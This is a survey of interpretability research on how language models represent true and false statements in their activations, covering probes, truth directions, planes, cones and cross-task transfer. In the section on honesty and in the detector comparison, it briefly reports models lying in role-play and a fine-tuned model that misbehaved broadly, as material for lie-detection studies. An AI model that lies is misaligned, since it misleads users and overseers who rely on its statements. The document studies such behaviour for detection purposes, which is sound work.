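# Shared Geometry of Truthful Representations in Neural Networks

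## Activations, true statements and what "shared" means

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. While it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. These differ between true and false sentences in a fairly regular way, so a simple classifier given only the activations can often tell the two apart. Researchers who work on the geometry of truth study what form this difference takes, whether it is the same for facts about astronomy, arithmetic and capital cities, and whether it is the same in networks that different companies trained separately. They need access to the activations, so most studies use models that their developers have published in full, usually ones with no more than about 14 billion parameters.

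### Inside the network

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) contains the sentences "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." They form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one content word and only one of them is true. A language model first splits each sentence into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and looks up a starting list of numbers for each token. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers (16 to 36 in the fourteen small models Vicidomini studied). The list at a given layer and token position is called an activation.

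Each layer has two components. The attention block moves information from one position in the sentence to another. The feedforward block transforms the information at a single position. Neither overwrites what was there before: each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. In symbols,

h(next layer) = h + a + f,

where h is the activation so far, a is what attention adds and f is what the feedforward block adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. Blocks write into it, later blocks read from it, and whatever one block has written stays there unless another actively deletes it. The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a step that rescales an activation to a standard size before or after a block.

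Because only attention moves information between tokens, Vicidomini records the activation at the full stop, which both sentences share. The two activations there are identical before the first layer, so any later difference must have come from "star" or "planet" through attention. When Vicidomini dropped the full stop and used the last word instead, true and false sentences were on average already slightly distinguishable before the first layer, which can only reflect the words themselves. Swapping a noun instead of inserting "not" is a similar precaution, because negation itself changes the activations.

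### Directions, subspaces and curves

An activation in one of Vicidomini's models has 1,536 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 1,536 dimensions. Distances, angles and straight lines work there as they do in three dimensions, even though nobody can picture so many dimensions. Across all fourteen of Vicidomini's models, activations have between 896 and 3,072 numbers, and in large models they can have tens of thousands.

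A direction is an arrow in that space. To find how far an activation lies along it, one multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the arrow and adds the results. Most directions mix all the coordinates. The coordinates themselves are mostly, but not entirely, arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues, setting layer normalisation aside, argued that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour, so a single coordinate should mean nothing in particular. However, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared 12 models from six families and found that their actual coordinates match one another better than randomly rotated ones do, though well short of the best achievable match.

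Several directions span a subspace, which is flat, like a sheet of paper through the middle of a room. A manifold is more general and can bend. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* collects examples from language models, such as months of the year in a loop and years of history along a smooth curve. The company also trained a small network to predict images of a car in a valley, and the car's positions formed a curve in activation space. Moving an activation along this curve moved the car smoothly over the hill, while moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve gave garbled images or made the car jump.

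What, then, can "low-dimensional" mean in a space of 1,536 dimensions? Subtract the "planet" activation from the "star" activation, and do the same for a few hundred other minimal pairs. Every difference is still a list of 1,536 numbers. If nearly all of them point along one line, the difference between true and false is one-dimensional; if it takes two or five directions to account for them, it is two- or five-dimensional. The other dimensions are not empty. They carry the topic, the grammar, guesses about the next word and much else. (A curve complicates the count: one number is enough to locate a point on it, yet the curve may wind through many dimensions.)

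### What a probe can show

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. Probes are usually linear. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b, where h is the activation vector, w is a direction and b is a constant, and classifies the statement as true if the score is above a threshold. The standard measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means false statements tend to score higher. On Vicidomini's model with 1,536-number activations, a linear probe reached 0.989 on 45 pairs of common facts and 0.854 on 250 pairs from a dataset with many obscure facts.

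With 1,536 numbers per sentence and only 90 sentences, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling, including a random one, so only its score on pairs left out of training is informative. Picking the best layer also raises the score by chance. When Vicidomini shuffled the true and false labels and kept the best of 29 layers, the score along a single direction still averaged 0.588. A two-way linear probe always uses one direction, so its success does not show that truth occupies only one.

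A probe can read information that the network doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that an activation may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. A probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies truth in its training examples.

To find out what the network uses, researchers have to interfere with it. Amnesic probing deletes the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction,

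h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and then checks whether the network's output gets worse. If it does, the deleted part mattered to that output. If it does not, little follows, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Activation patching works the other way round, by transplanting the relevant part of the "star" activation into a run on the "planet" sentence. Steering adds a direction outright, and Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used it to make models label false statements as true, which is evidence of use and not only of readability.

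### From latent knowledge to geometry

The question grew out of a worry about supervision. A model that learns to imitate people will repeat their mistakes, and one that learns to please human raters may produce falsehoods the raters cannot catch. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to bypass the output and look for the answer in the activations, without telling the probe which answers were right. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the words "Yes" and "No" do not give the game away, and then fits a linear probe that assigns the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true. The probe minimises

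[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second rules out giving every statement a probability of 0.5. Across ten datasets and five models, the method's average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

That formula has no term for truth, however, so any feature that takes opposite values in the two versions will satisfy it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) repeats the objection that the most prominent such feature need not be knowledge. After finding a direction that worked, researchers therefore still had to examine what it represented and how it lay relative to other directions, which made the search for hidden answers partly a study of geometry. Marks and Tegmark did this with plain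 factual statements.

### Four things called truth

The simplest sense of "truthful" is the truth of a statement the network reads. "The Sun is a planet" is false no matter who wrote it. Marks and Tegmark use only this sense, and explicitly exclude cases such as a request for a wrong answer followed by "Paris is in Egypt", where the sentence is false but follows the instruction.

The correctness of the model's own answer is another matter, because a network can produce a wrong answer while its activations still sort right answers from wrong ones. Burns and colleagues put a string of wrongly answered questions in front of the real ones. For one model, UnifiedQA, this cut the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. Contrast-consistent search, reading candidate answers from the same model's activations, went from 82.1% to 83.8%. (They add that the prefix may have done its damage simply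 by being unusual text.)

A model's confidence in an answer can differ from whether the answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, describes a model that answers 197 to "What is 14 x 14?" and, when asked separately whether that is correct, assigns a probability of 0.86 to "Yes". The right answer is 196. Lu collected wrong answers that a model endorsed and right answers that it rejected, from four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Directions fitted to separate right answers from wrong ones often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. So a probe that seems to detect correctness, when tested on ordinary cases where the model's judgement matches the truth, may largely be detecting that judgement. Lu kept only confident judgements, on questions the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so the study does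 not show how common such conflicts are. There is also more than one kind of confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work in which the direction behind a model's stated confidence was nearly orthogonal to a probe for accuracy.

Honesty is saying what one represents as true. The model that answers 197 and endorses it is wrong but, as far as anyone can tell, honest. In role-play, a model can say things it does not represent as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to speak as historical figures. The copies answered questions about their identity in character 98.4% of the time. But falsehoods that the figures would have accepted, such as a luminiferous aether that carries light (for Darwin), moved by only 0.05 on a probe scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average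 true one. Larger shifts are possible on this scale. In a copy whose training made it misbehave broadly, falsehoods that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators moved by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand and allow that the probe may track something like coherence instead. Whether role-play counts as lying depends on what the model's statements are compared with. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares them with what the ordinary assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and counts any contradiction as a lie.

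These four usually agree, and when they do, a probe for one works passably for another. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on factual statements carry over to multiple-choice questions and summaries, and can filter out false answers that a model has generated. But the agreement also makes the results hard to interpret. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe trained only on cases where the model gave the answer its instructions prescribed cannot distinguish truth from the prescribed answer, and that further tests on such cases will not reveal the confusion. Only cases where the candidates disagree can reveal it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also points out that labels record how the world is, while a model may have no information about the fact in question. Most work on shared geometry concerns statements that a network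 reads, so its results do not establish whether the network answers correctly, how sure it is, or whether it is honest.

### What "shared" can mean

"Shared" can mean that different topics have common structure within a single network. One test is to fit a direction to pairs of true and false statements about the Sun and the planets, then apply it to pairs about capital cities. If the direction still separates true from false, the two topics share at least part of their structure. If it fails but a new probe trained on the capital-city pairs succeeds, the information is present for both topics but lies along different directions.

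A claim about separate networks is harder to test. One model's activations may have 1,536 numbers and another's 3,072, so a direction in one can't be compared directly with a direction in the other. Equal widths would hardly help, because individual coordinates tell us little on their own. A probe score of 0.95 on each network shows only that both contain the information. Testing the claim requires comparing how the two networks arrange the same set of sentences, or fitting a function that turns one network's activations into the other's. One such claim is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that different networks converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they grow more capable.

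Sharing can also mean that a structure persists from layer to layer. Directions can be compared directly across a transformer's layers because they all write into the same residual stream. *Representations in Motion* (2026) treats concept directions, including truth, as changing through the network, although the stream's additive design might suggest that a direction stays fixed once written. A probe trained at layer 10 can therefore fail at layer 20 even when truth is just as easy to decode there.

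None of these claims implies the others. For example, two networks might each have a separate truth direction for every topic, with the same angles between those directions in both networks. They would then share an arrangement, though neither would have a single direction for truth. If the directions change from layer to layer, whether two networks match will also depend partly on the choice of layer in each.

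## The shape of truth inside one network

Subtracting the average activation of some false statements from the average activation of some true ones always gives a single vector, however the network represents truth. A claim about the shape of that representation therefore needs more evidence. Researchers have compared the difference vectors of several kinds of statement, looked for what remains after deleting one vector, and intervened to change the network's answers. They have proposed four shapes.

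The simplest possible shape is a single direction t. In that case, the difference between the network's representations of true and false statements is a positive multiple of t for every kind of statement. A probe fitted to one kind should work on all the others, and once t is removed from the representations, a second probe should be unable to tell true statements from false ones.

If truth is represented in a plane, the difference vector varies with the kind of statement, but it is always a combination of the same two vectors. The evidence for a plane is a probe that works on one kind of statement but fails or reverses on another, while two vectors account for both. A k-dimensional subspace extends this to k vectors, and researchers estimate k by adding dimensions until the separation between true and false statements stops improving.

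A cone contains every combination of k vectors with weights of zero or more. Intervening with any vector in the cone must change the network's answers in the same way; it isn't enough that a probe can read truth from the vectors. The weights can't be negative because reversing a vector that pushes answers towards "true" gives one that pushes them towards "false". To test for a cone, researchers draw random vectors from it and check that each one has this effect.

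### One direction

The evidence for a single direction comes largely from Marks and Tegmark's experiments on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wanted statements that the models were very likely to understand, so each of their main datasets has one topic and one template: cities and their countries, Spanish words and their English meanings, or comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other datasets negate these sentences with "not" or join two of them with "and" or "or". They also ran tests on messier datasets from earlier work.

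They first used activation patching to find where in the network to look. They asked a model to label the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE, and replaced its activations one at a time with those from a run that had "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". The answer shifted when they replaced activations at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, or in a late group that already held the answer. They took their activations from the second group because it was the natural place for a summary of the whole statement.

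Their probe needs no optimisation. If μ₊ is the average activation of the true statements and μ₋ that of the false ones, the direction is

t = μ₊ − μ₋.

This is the difference-of-means probe. The usual alternative, logistic regression, finds the weights that best predict the labels, but Marks and Tegmark explain that these weights may not point along the direction that represents truth. Suppose truth lies along one direction and an unrelated property, such as the size of the city, lies along another that is not perpendicular to it. Variation in size then adds noise to the scores along the truth direction. Logistic regression changes its direction to reduce this noise. The new direction classifies statements better but no longer points along truth. In the difference of means, size cancels out as long as true and false statements mention equally large cities. To classify new statements from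 the same dataset, one can make a similar correction by using Σ⁻¹t, where t is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class.

In the two larger models, probes trained on one topic worked well on very different ones. Probes trained only on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than" together) classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy, whichever fitting method Marks and Tegmark used. They also checked whether the probes were detecting probable text instead of true text. In the negated translations, a statement's truth was strongly negatively correlated (−0.89) with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave it. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of this sort, so the truth probes must have detected something other than probability.

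To test causation, they added the direction t to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's label moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction from the city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. Logistic regression on the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well. The gap was smaller in the largest model, where difference-of-means scored 0.81 and 0.95 and logistic regression scored 0.61 and 1.00.

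One control weakens the causal evidence. A difference-of-means direction taken from likely and unlikely text that contained no facts scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because truth and probability are strongly correlated in the affirmative translations used for the test. If so, success at changing labels on one dataset does not establish that a direction represents truth.

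Some of Marks and Tegmark's plots also did not fit a single truth direction. At layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter model, the axis separating true from false statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the axis for their negations. The two axes pointed in opposite directions in earlier layers and lined up in later ones. Statements using "larger than" and "smaller than" had opposite axes in this model but shared an axis in the largest model. Marks and Tegmark proposed that the plots reflected two features, truth and another that might be close association, as between "Beijing" and "China". Close association correlates positively with truth in affirmative sentences and negatively in negated ones.

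### A plane for affirmative and negated statements

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into an explicit model. They give each statement a truth label τ, which is +1 for true and −1 for false, and each dataset a polarity p, which is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. They then approximate the activation of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P,

where μ is the average activation for that dataset. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true whatever the polarity. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. Ordinary least squares gives both vectors.

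In this equation, the difference between true and false is proportional to t_G + t_P for affirmative statements (p = +1) and to t_G − t_P for negated ones (p = −1). A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum, so it fails on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found that comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" separate along t_G alone, as if they had no polarity. This is a reason to describe the plane by t_G and t_P, although an affirmative and a negated direction would span it too.

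Vicidomini gives an example from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each fact appears as a true and a false statement, in both affirmative and negated form. An axis fitted to the affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative facts. On negated facts its AUC was 0.079, meaning it ranked the false statement above the true one in about 92% of pairs. The general direction, the sum of the affirmative and negated difference vectors, had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated facts.

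The angle between the two difference vectors shows how this happens. The cosine of an angle is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Here it was −0.415, which is an angle of about 115 degrees. If we assume for simplicity that the two vectors are equally long, then t_G and t_P are at right angles, and t_P is about 1.56 times as long as t_G. If we also ignore everything else in the activations, four sentences about the Sun would lie as follows.

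| Sentence | Truth | Position along t_G | Position along t_P | Score on the affirmative axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun is a star. | true | 1 | 1.56 | 3.4 |
| The Sun is a planet. | false | −1 | −1.56 | −3.4 |
| The Sun is not a planet. | true | 1 | −1.56 | −1.4 |
| The Sun is not a star. | false | −1 | 1.56 | 1.4 |

The affirmative axis is the vector (1, 1.56), and a sentence's score is the dot product of its position with that vector. This score puts the third sentence below the fourth because the polarity-sensitive part outweighs the general part. Using only the position along t_G places all four sentences correctly.

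The same arithmetic accounts for another of Vicidomini's results. The axis in that paper is the unit vector v that maximises Σ(dᵢ·v)², where dᵢ is the difference between the two activations of minimal pair i. Because the terms are squared, the axis can be computed without knowing which sentence of a pair is true. Labels are needed only to decide which end of the axis means "true". When Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs, this axis had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. This is expected if t_P is longer than t_G, because a method that ignores signs keeps the longer vector. A difference of means over an even mixture would instead leave t_G, since t_P enters with opposite signs and cancels.

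Bürger and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related difference lies in this plane. They used six topics, each in affirmative, negated, "and" and "or" versions. They centred the activations in each dataset, then averaged those for true and false statements separately. To these averages they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation. For affirmative statements in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one direction accounted for about 60% of the variation between the averages. For affirmative and negated statements together, the first two directions accounted for a little more than 60%, and had cosines of 0.87 and 0.93 with t_G and t_P respectively. Adding the "and" and "or" statements produced no prominent third direction. They report the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma and Llama 2 models.

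That still leaves more than a third of the variation outside the plane. When Bürger and colleagues deleted both directions from the training activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, presumably by using features specific to that topic. After the deletion, a probe trained on affirmative and negated statements no longer generalized to other kinds of statements. But adding "and" statements to its training data restored its performance on "and" and "or" statements, so these have some truth-related structure of their own. This extra structure adds little in practice, because t_G already works on these statements when it isn't deleted.

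The plane also made only a modest difference to classification. Bürger and colleagues built a detector from t_G and a second direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences regardless of truth. It was about as accurate as logistic regression trained on both polarities when tested on unseen topics (93.9% against 94.5%), and somewhat more accurate on statements with "and" or "or" (75.1% against 70.2%). Its largest gain over logistic regression (95% against 79%) came on 104 clear-cut replies that the model had generated in role-play, 49 of them lies. Logistic regression can find a direction that works for both polarities if its training data contain both, and the plane is useful mainly because it explains why both are needed.

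### What a single axis misses

Even without negation, Vicidomini's axis separates true from false less well than a linear probe that can use all 1,536 numbers in the activation. All the pairs below are affirmative, and the scores come from pairs left out of the fitting.

| Material (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | Pairs | Single axis | Full linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
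| CounterFact, with many obscure facts | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Vicidomini attributes the results in the first two rows to what the model has learned. The model correctly completed only 32% of 200 CounterFact prompts. On this reading, truth is concentrated along one direction for facts the model has learned, while the weaker signal for facts it hasn't learned is spread over many. The third row also reflects mixing, since a single axis has to represent truth for material whose truth directions differ.

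The evidence for the knowledge effect is weak. The gap grows by only 0.011 between the first two rows, and Vicidomini puts the sampling error of a single AUC on 250 pairs at about 0.022. Vicidomini also measured the gap on CounterFact in fourteen models and reports that within each model family it shrinks as the share of known facts rises. The Llama models fit this pattern, but from the 0.5- to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share rises from 28% to 32% and the gap also rises, from 0.057 to 0.062. The two Granite models also depart slightly from the pattern. The instruction-tuned Gemma model has a slightly lower share of known facts than the base model, yet its gap is 0.007 against 0.098. The evidence does support a drop in the axis's own score, from 0.938 to 0.792, when the facts become obscure. That drop is a loss of separation between true and false statements, which need not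 involve any extra dimensions.

A more basic problem with treating the gap as a count of dimensions is that the full probe also uses a single direction, only a better-chosen one. The blurring that Marks and Tegmark describe would produce a gap between the direction of largest difference and the best direction for classifying even if truth lay on a single line. The axis fails more clearly on the mixture, but one well-chosen direction still reached 0.841 there. As with negation, the largest difference in a mixture may not be the one that tracks truth throughout.

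Vicidomini also looked for a second coordinate that would help. On CounterFact, adding the second-largest direction of difference to the axis raised AUC by 0.003. Using the axis scores from all layers instead of only the best layer changed AUC by between −0.015 and +0.019, depending on the test. The most obvious candidates therefore add almost nothing, but others might help, since the full probe still does better.

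### Cones

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, used interventions to look for several directions that each control a model's verdict on a statement. Their method came from other researchers' work on how models refuse harmful requests. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, chemical symbols and classes of animals.

Formally, a k-dimensional cone consists of the vectors

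λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₖvₖ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and not all of them zero,

where v₁ to vₖ have length one and are at right angles to one another. Yu and colleagues found these vectors by gradient descent, with three goals. Adding a vector to the activations of a false statement should make the model answer "Yes". Deleting it from the activations of a true statement should make the model answer "No". And the model's responses to unrelated instructions should change as little as possible. They then drew 64 random vectors from each cone and deleted them one at a time, at every layer and position. The table has the percentage of correct answers that became wrong, averaged over the sampled vectors. The one-dimensional case is the difference-of-means direction.

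| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

Cones of up to five dimensions worked almost perfectly in the three larger models but mostly failed in the two small ones. On unrelated instructions, the models' output probabilities moved only slightly, and the average changes were well below the limit Yu and colleagues had set in advance.

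Deleting vectors helps this test distinguish several directions that affect the answer from only one. Suppose only one direction, g, affected the answer. One could still choose five vectors at right angles to one another, each with a cosine of about 0.45 with g. Adding any of them, or any mixture with positive weights, would push the activation along g, so a test that only added vectors could find a five-dimensional cone even though only one direction mattered. Deleting one of the five would remove only about a fifth of the component along g, which is much less likely to reverse an answer. The results for the larger models are therefore evidence that more than one direction affects the answer.

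Those directions may not all represent truth. The search selects for any vector whose deletion turns "Yes" into "No" without disturbing unrelated text, so it could find a direction that helps the model recall which country a city is in, or one involved in producing the word "Yes". Yu and colleagues suggest that the directions may correspond to things like certainty or particular subject areas, but they did not identify what any of them represents.

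Yu and colleagues also compared the cone's vectors with the difference-of-means direction. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the first vector's cosine with that direction was between 0.12 and 0.23, and all the others' were around a billionth. They take this to mean that the difference of means captures only one facet of truth. But two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.01 or 0.02, so values as small as a billionth look like the result of a constraint in the fitting procedure plus rounding error. If so, they aren't evidence about the network.

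### Two to eight dimensions

The highest count comes from *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 11 models with between 124 million and 14 billion parameters. It examines the correctness of answers rather than the truth of free-standing statements. The researchers give the network a question followed by a right or wrong answer, mostly from TruthfulQA, and apply a probe to the activation at the last token.

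Cho and colleagues used partial least squares, which finds directions one by one, choosing each for how strongly it varies with the labels. They then trained a linear probe on the first k directions and varied k. In every model, AUC peaked at between two and eight dimensions and then fell. For GPT-2, the smallest model, AUC was 0.718 with one dimension, 0.758 with three and 0.621 with 32. It varied much less for the largest model, from 0.927 with one dimension to 0.951 with two and 0.939 with 32. They infer that correctness occupies only a few dimensions, because the later ones add noise and no information.

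However, the second and third dimensions only let the probe tilt its single direction, much as Σ⁻¹ does in Marks and Tegmark's correction. The peak thus measures how many dimensions the probe needs to estimate a good direction from a limited number of labels, and correctness itself could vary along fewer dimensions. The location of the peak also depends on the procedure. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, it was at five dimensions in the main experiment and at twelve in a second experiment with a slightly different set-up, though the difference between eight and twelve there was within the noise. On three other question sets, it was at two, three and five.

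The comparison of detectors also points to a simple structure. Cho and colleagues averaged the activations of correct and incorrect answers separately, then classified each new answer by the nearer average. Inside an eight-dimensional subspace, this rule came within about 0.02 AUC of a trained linear probe in all nine models they compared. It also needs few labels, reaching 0.69 on GPT-2 with 25 examples, roughly 90% of its score on the full data. Giving each class two or three averages instead of one made the results slightly worse, so neither class seems to consist of several distinct clusters. Without the reduction to a subspace, the rule still scored between 0.72 and 0.91. Correct and incorrect answers appear to form two broad, overlapping clouds of similar shape, shifted relative to each other.

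To test whether this direction affects behaviour, Cho and colleagues added it to the activations of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as it answered 617 TruthfulQA questions that they had not used to find the direction. The error rate was 56% without steering. Steering at the strongest setting raised it to 61% one way and lowered it to 52% the other way, a difference of 9.1 points before rounding. Random directions and directions at right angles to the learned one changed the error rate by less than a point. Across six models, the difference from steering along the learned direction ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. They judged correctness by automatically counting the words each answer shared with the reference answers, a crude measure that they also used for the control directions.

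In the erasure test, Cho and colleagues deleted the direction that carried most of the information about correctness and trained a new probe on what remained. AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models tested. They note that this is weak evidence about the number of dimensions, because with only two labels, removing one direction can in theory defeat every linear probe. They also used a second method, which repeatedly fits a probe and deletes its direction. After 32 rounds, AUC was still between 0.58 and 0.75. They interpret the gradual decline as a sign that most of the signal lies in a few directions, but a good deal evidently survived outside the deleted ones.

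Cho and colleagues base their limit on the number of causal dimensions on a third experiment, distributed alignment search. This method learns k directions such that swapping the corresponding part of the activation between a correct and an incorrect answer flips a prediction. The best k was between one and five, but the scores barely depend on k. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model they were 0.943 with one dimension and 0.944 with three, so the result is compatible with a single dimension. It is also weaker causal evidence than the steering, because the search used stored activations and tested whether a classifier's prediction flipped, not the language model's own answer.

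All of these numbers except the steering results were measured on answers supplied to the model. On multiple-choice questions from another dataset, the two-averages detector scored 0.957 on supplied answers but 0.688 on answers the model generated itself.

### Does the word "manifold" fit?

A flat subspace is also a manifold, but the word usually suggests a curved one. Cho and colleagues use it mainly for the whole cloud of activations, covering both correct and incorrect answers. They estimated from the distances between neighbouring points that this cloud has about 8 to 12 dimensions at the layers where correctness is easiest to read. That figure reflects all the ways the questions and answers differ, not just correctness. The same kind of estimate barely beat guessing when used to detect wrong answers.

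Cho and colleagues found no curvature for correctness itself. If the two classes lay on curved surfaces, methods that follow the local shape of the data should beat a flat boundary. But on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, a linear probe scored 0.885, compared with 0.875 for a nearest-neighbour classifier and 0.878 for a support vector machine that allows curved boundaries. In a separate comparison, a different curved-boundary method beat the linear probe by one point, well within the variation between test sets. They conclude that the subspace is linear throughout. However, they ran these tests inside an eight-dimensional subspace that a linear method had selected, so they could not have detected curvature outside it.

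Vicidomini had earlier proposed a different non-linear structure, in which falsehood is a rotation and the angle in a plane indicates whether a statement is true. In Vicidomini's test on the common facts, the angle scored 0.928 and the plain axis scored 0.938. Simulated data with no rotation produced the same apparent effect, because a point on the negative side of an axis has an angle near 180 degrees. Vicidomini withdrew the proposal.

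The cones don't imply curvature either. A cone has flat sides and lies inside an ordinary subspace, and Yu and colleagues state that finding several working directions does not prove that the representation is non-linear. Bürger and colleagues leave open whether other types of statement would reveal non-linear structure.

These studies also can't show whether truth forms a curve, because they label every statement or answer as simply true or false. Two labels give two clouds of points, with nothing in between to trace a path. The curves that Goodfire found in activations trace quantities with many values, such as years or the position of a car. To find a curve for truth, researchers would need a graded property, such as how probable a claim is, and would have to show that moving an activation along the curve changes the model's answers more smoothly than moving it in a straight line. "Subspace"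 is the more accurate word until someone does that.

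## Whether one structure serves every kind of truth

Most of the evidence for a truth direction or plane comes from short factual sentences. A stronger claim is that one linear structure covers every topic, task and format, so that the same direction separates true from false in statements about cities, answers to exam questions, summaries of articles and remarks in the middle of a conversation. If this is right, a probe trained on enough kinds of material should also work on kinds it wasn't trained on.

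### One probe for many tasks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* by training a single probe on many datasets. They first trained a logistic regression probe only on TruthfulQA, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. It classified 82% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly, but only 54% of the answers in eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether the answers in those eight datasets were correct gave 63%.

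They then assembled 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, in which each example is a prompt followed by a right or wrong answer. They trained on 41 datasets from 14 of the tasks and tested on the eight datasets from the other three tasks: answering questions from memory, summarising articles, and choosing how a passage continues.

Their probe uses the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units in an attention block, instead of the residual stream. They trained a small probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads, picked the best one or two for each training dataset, and joined the outputs of the chosen heads into one vector. The "hyperplane" of the title is the flat boundary between true and false in that space, perpendicular to the probe's direction. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on the eight test datasets.

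| Method | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 64.8 | 72.7 | 59.1 |
| Probability of the answer | 60.9 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| Logistic regression probe | 69.2 | 72.6 | 72.2 |
| Difference-of-means probe | 70.5 | 73.9 | 77.1 |

The probe's accuracy tended to rise as Liu and colleagues added training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. This may be because each dataset has its own accidental clues to which answers are right, and mixing many datasets stops the probe from relying on any of them.

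Still, 70% is a modest score, and on the larger Llama model the best probe was only about one point better than asking the model directly. Logistic regression on the smaller Llama model improved from 69% to 71% when the training data included other datasets from the same task, and to 79% when it included examples from the test dataset. So much of what separates right from wrong answers is specific to the individual dataset. Some of it may be unrelated to truth. On one set of summaries, accuracy rose from 66% to 90% when examples from that set were added to the training data, but GPT-4 had written the wrong summaries, so the probe may have learned to recognise GPT-4's style.

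### Separate directions for separate tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). They had three models with up to 8 billion parameters generate their own answers to questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology, simple arithmetic and harder mathematical word problems. Another language model marked the answers, and they trained a probe to predict the marks from the activation at the end of each answer.

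Probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets, but those trained on biology and mathematics were of little use on other datasets. The cosine between two probes was usually below 0.5, and pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59). A probe trained on six datasets together did not work well on the seventh. Neither did the best weighted sum of six separate probes, or a larger non-linear classifier.

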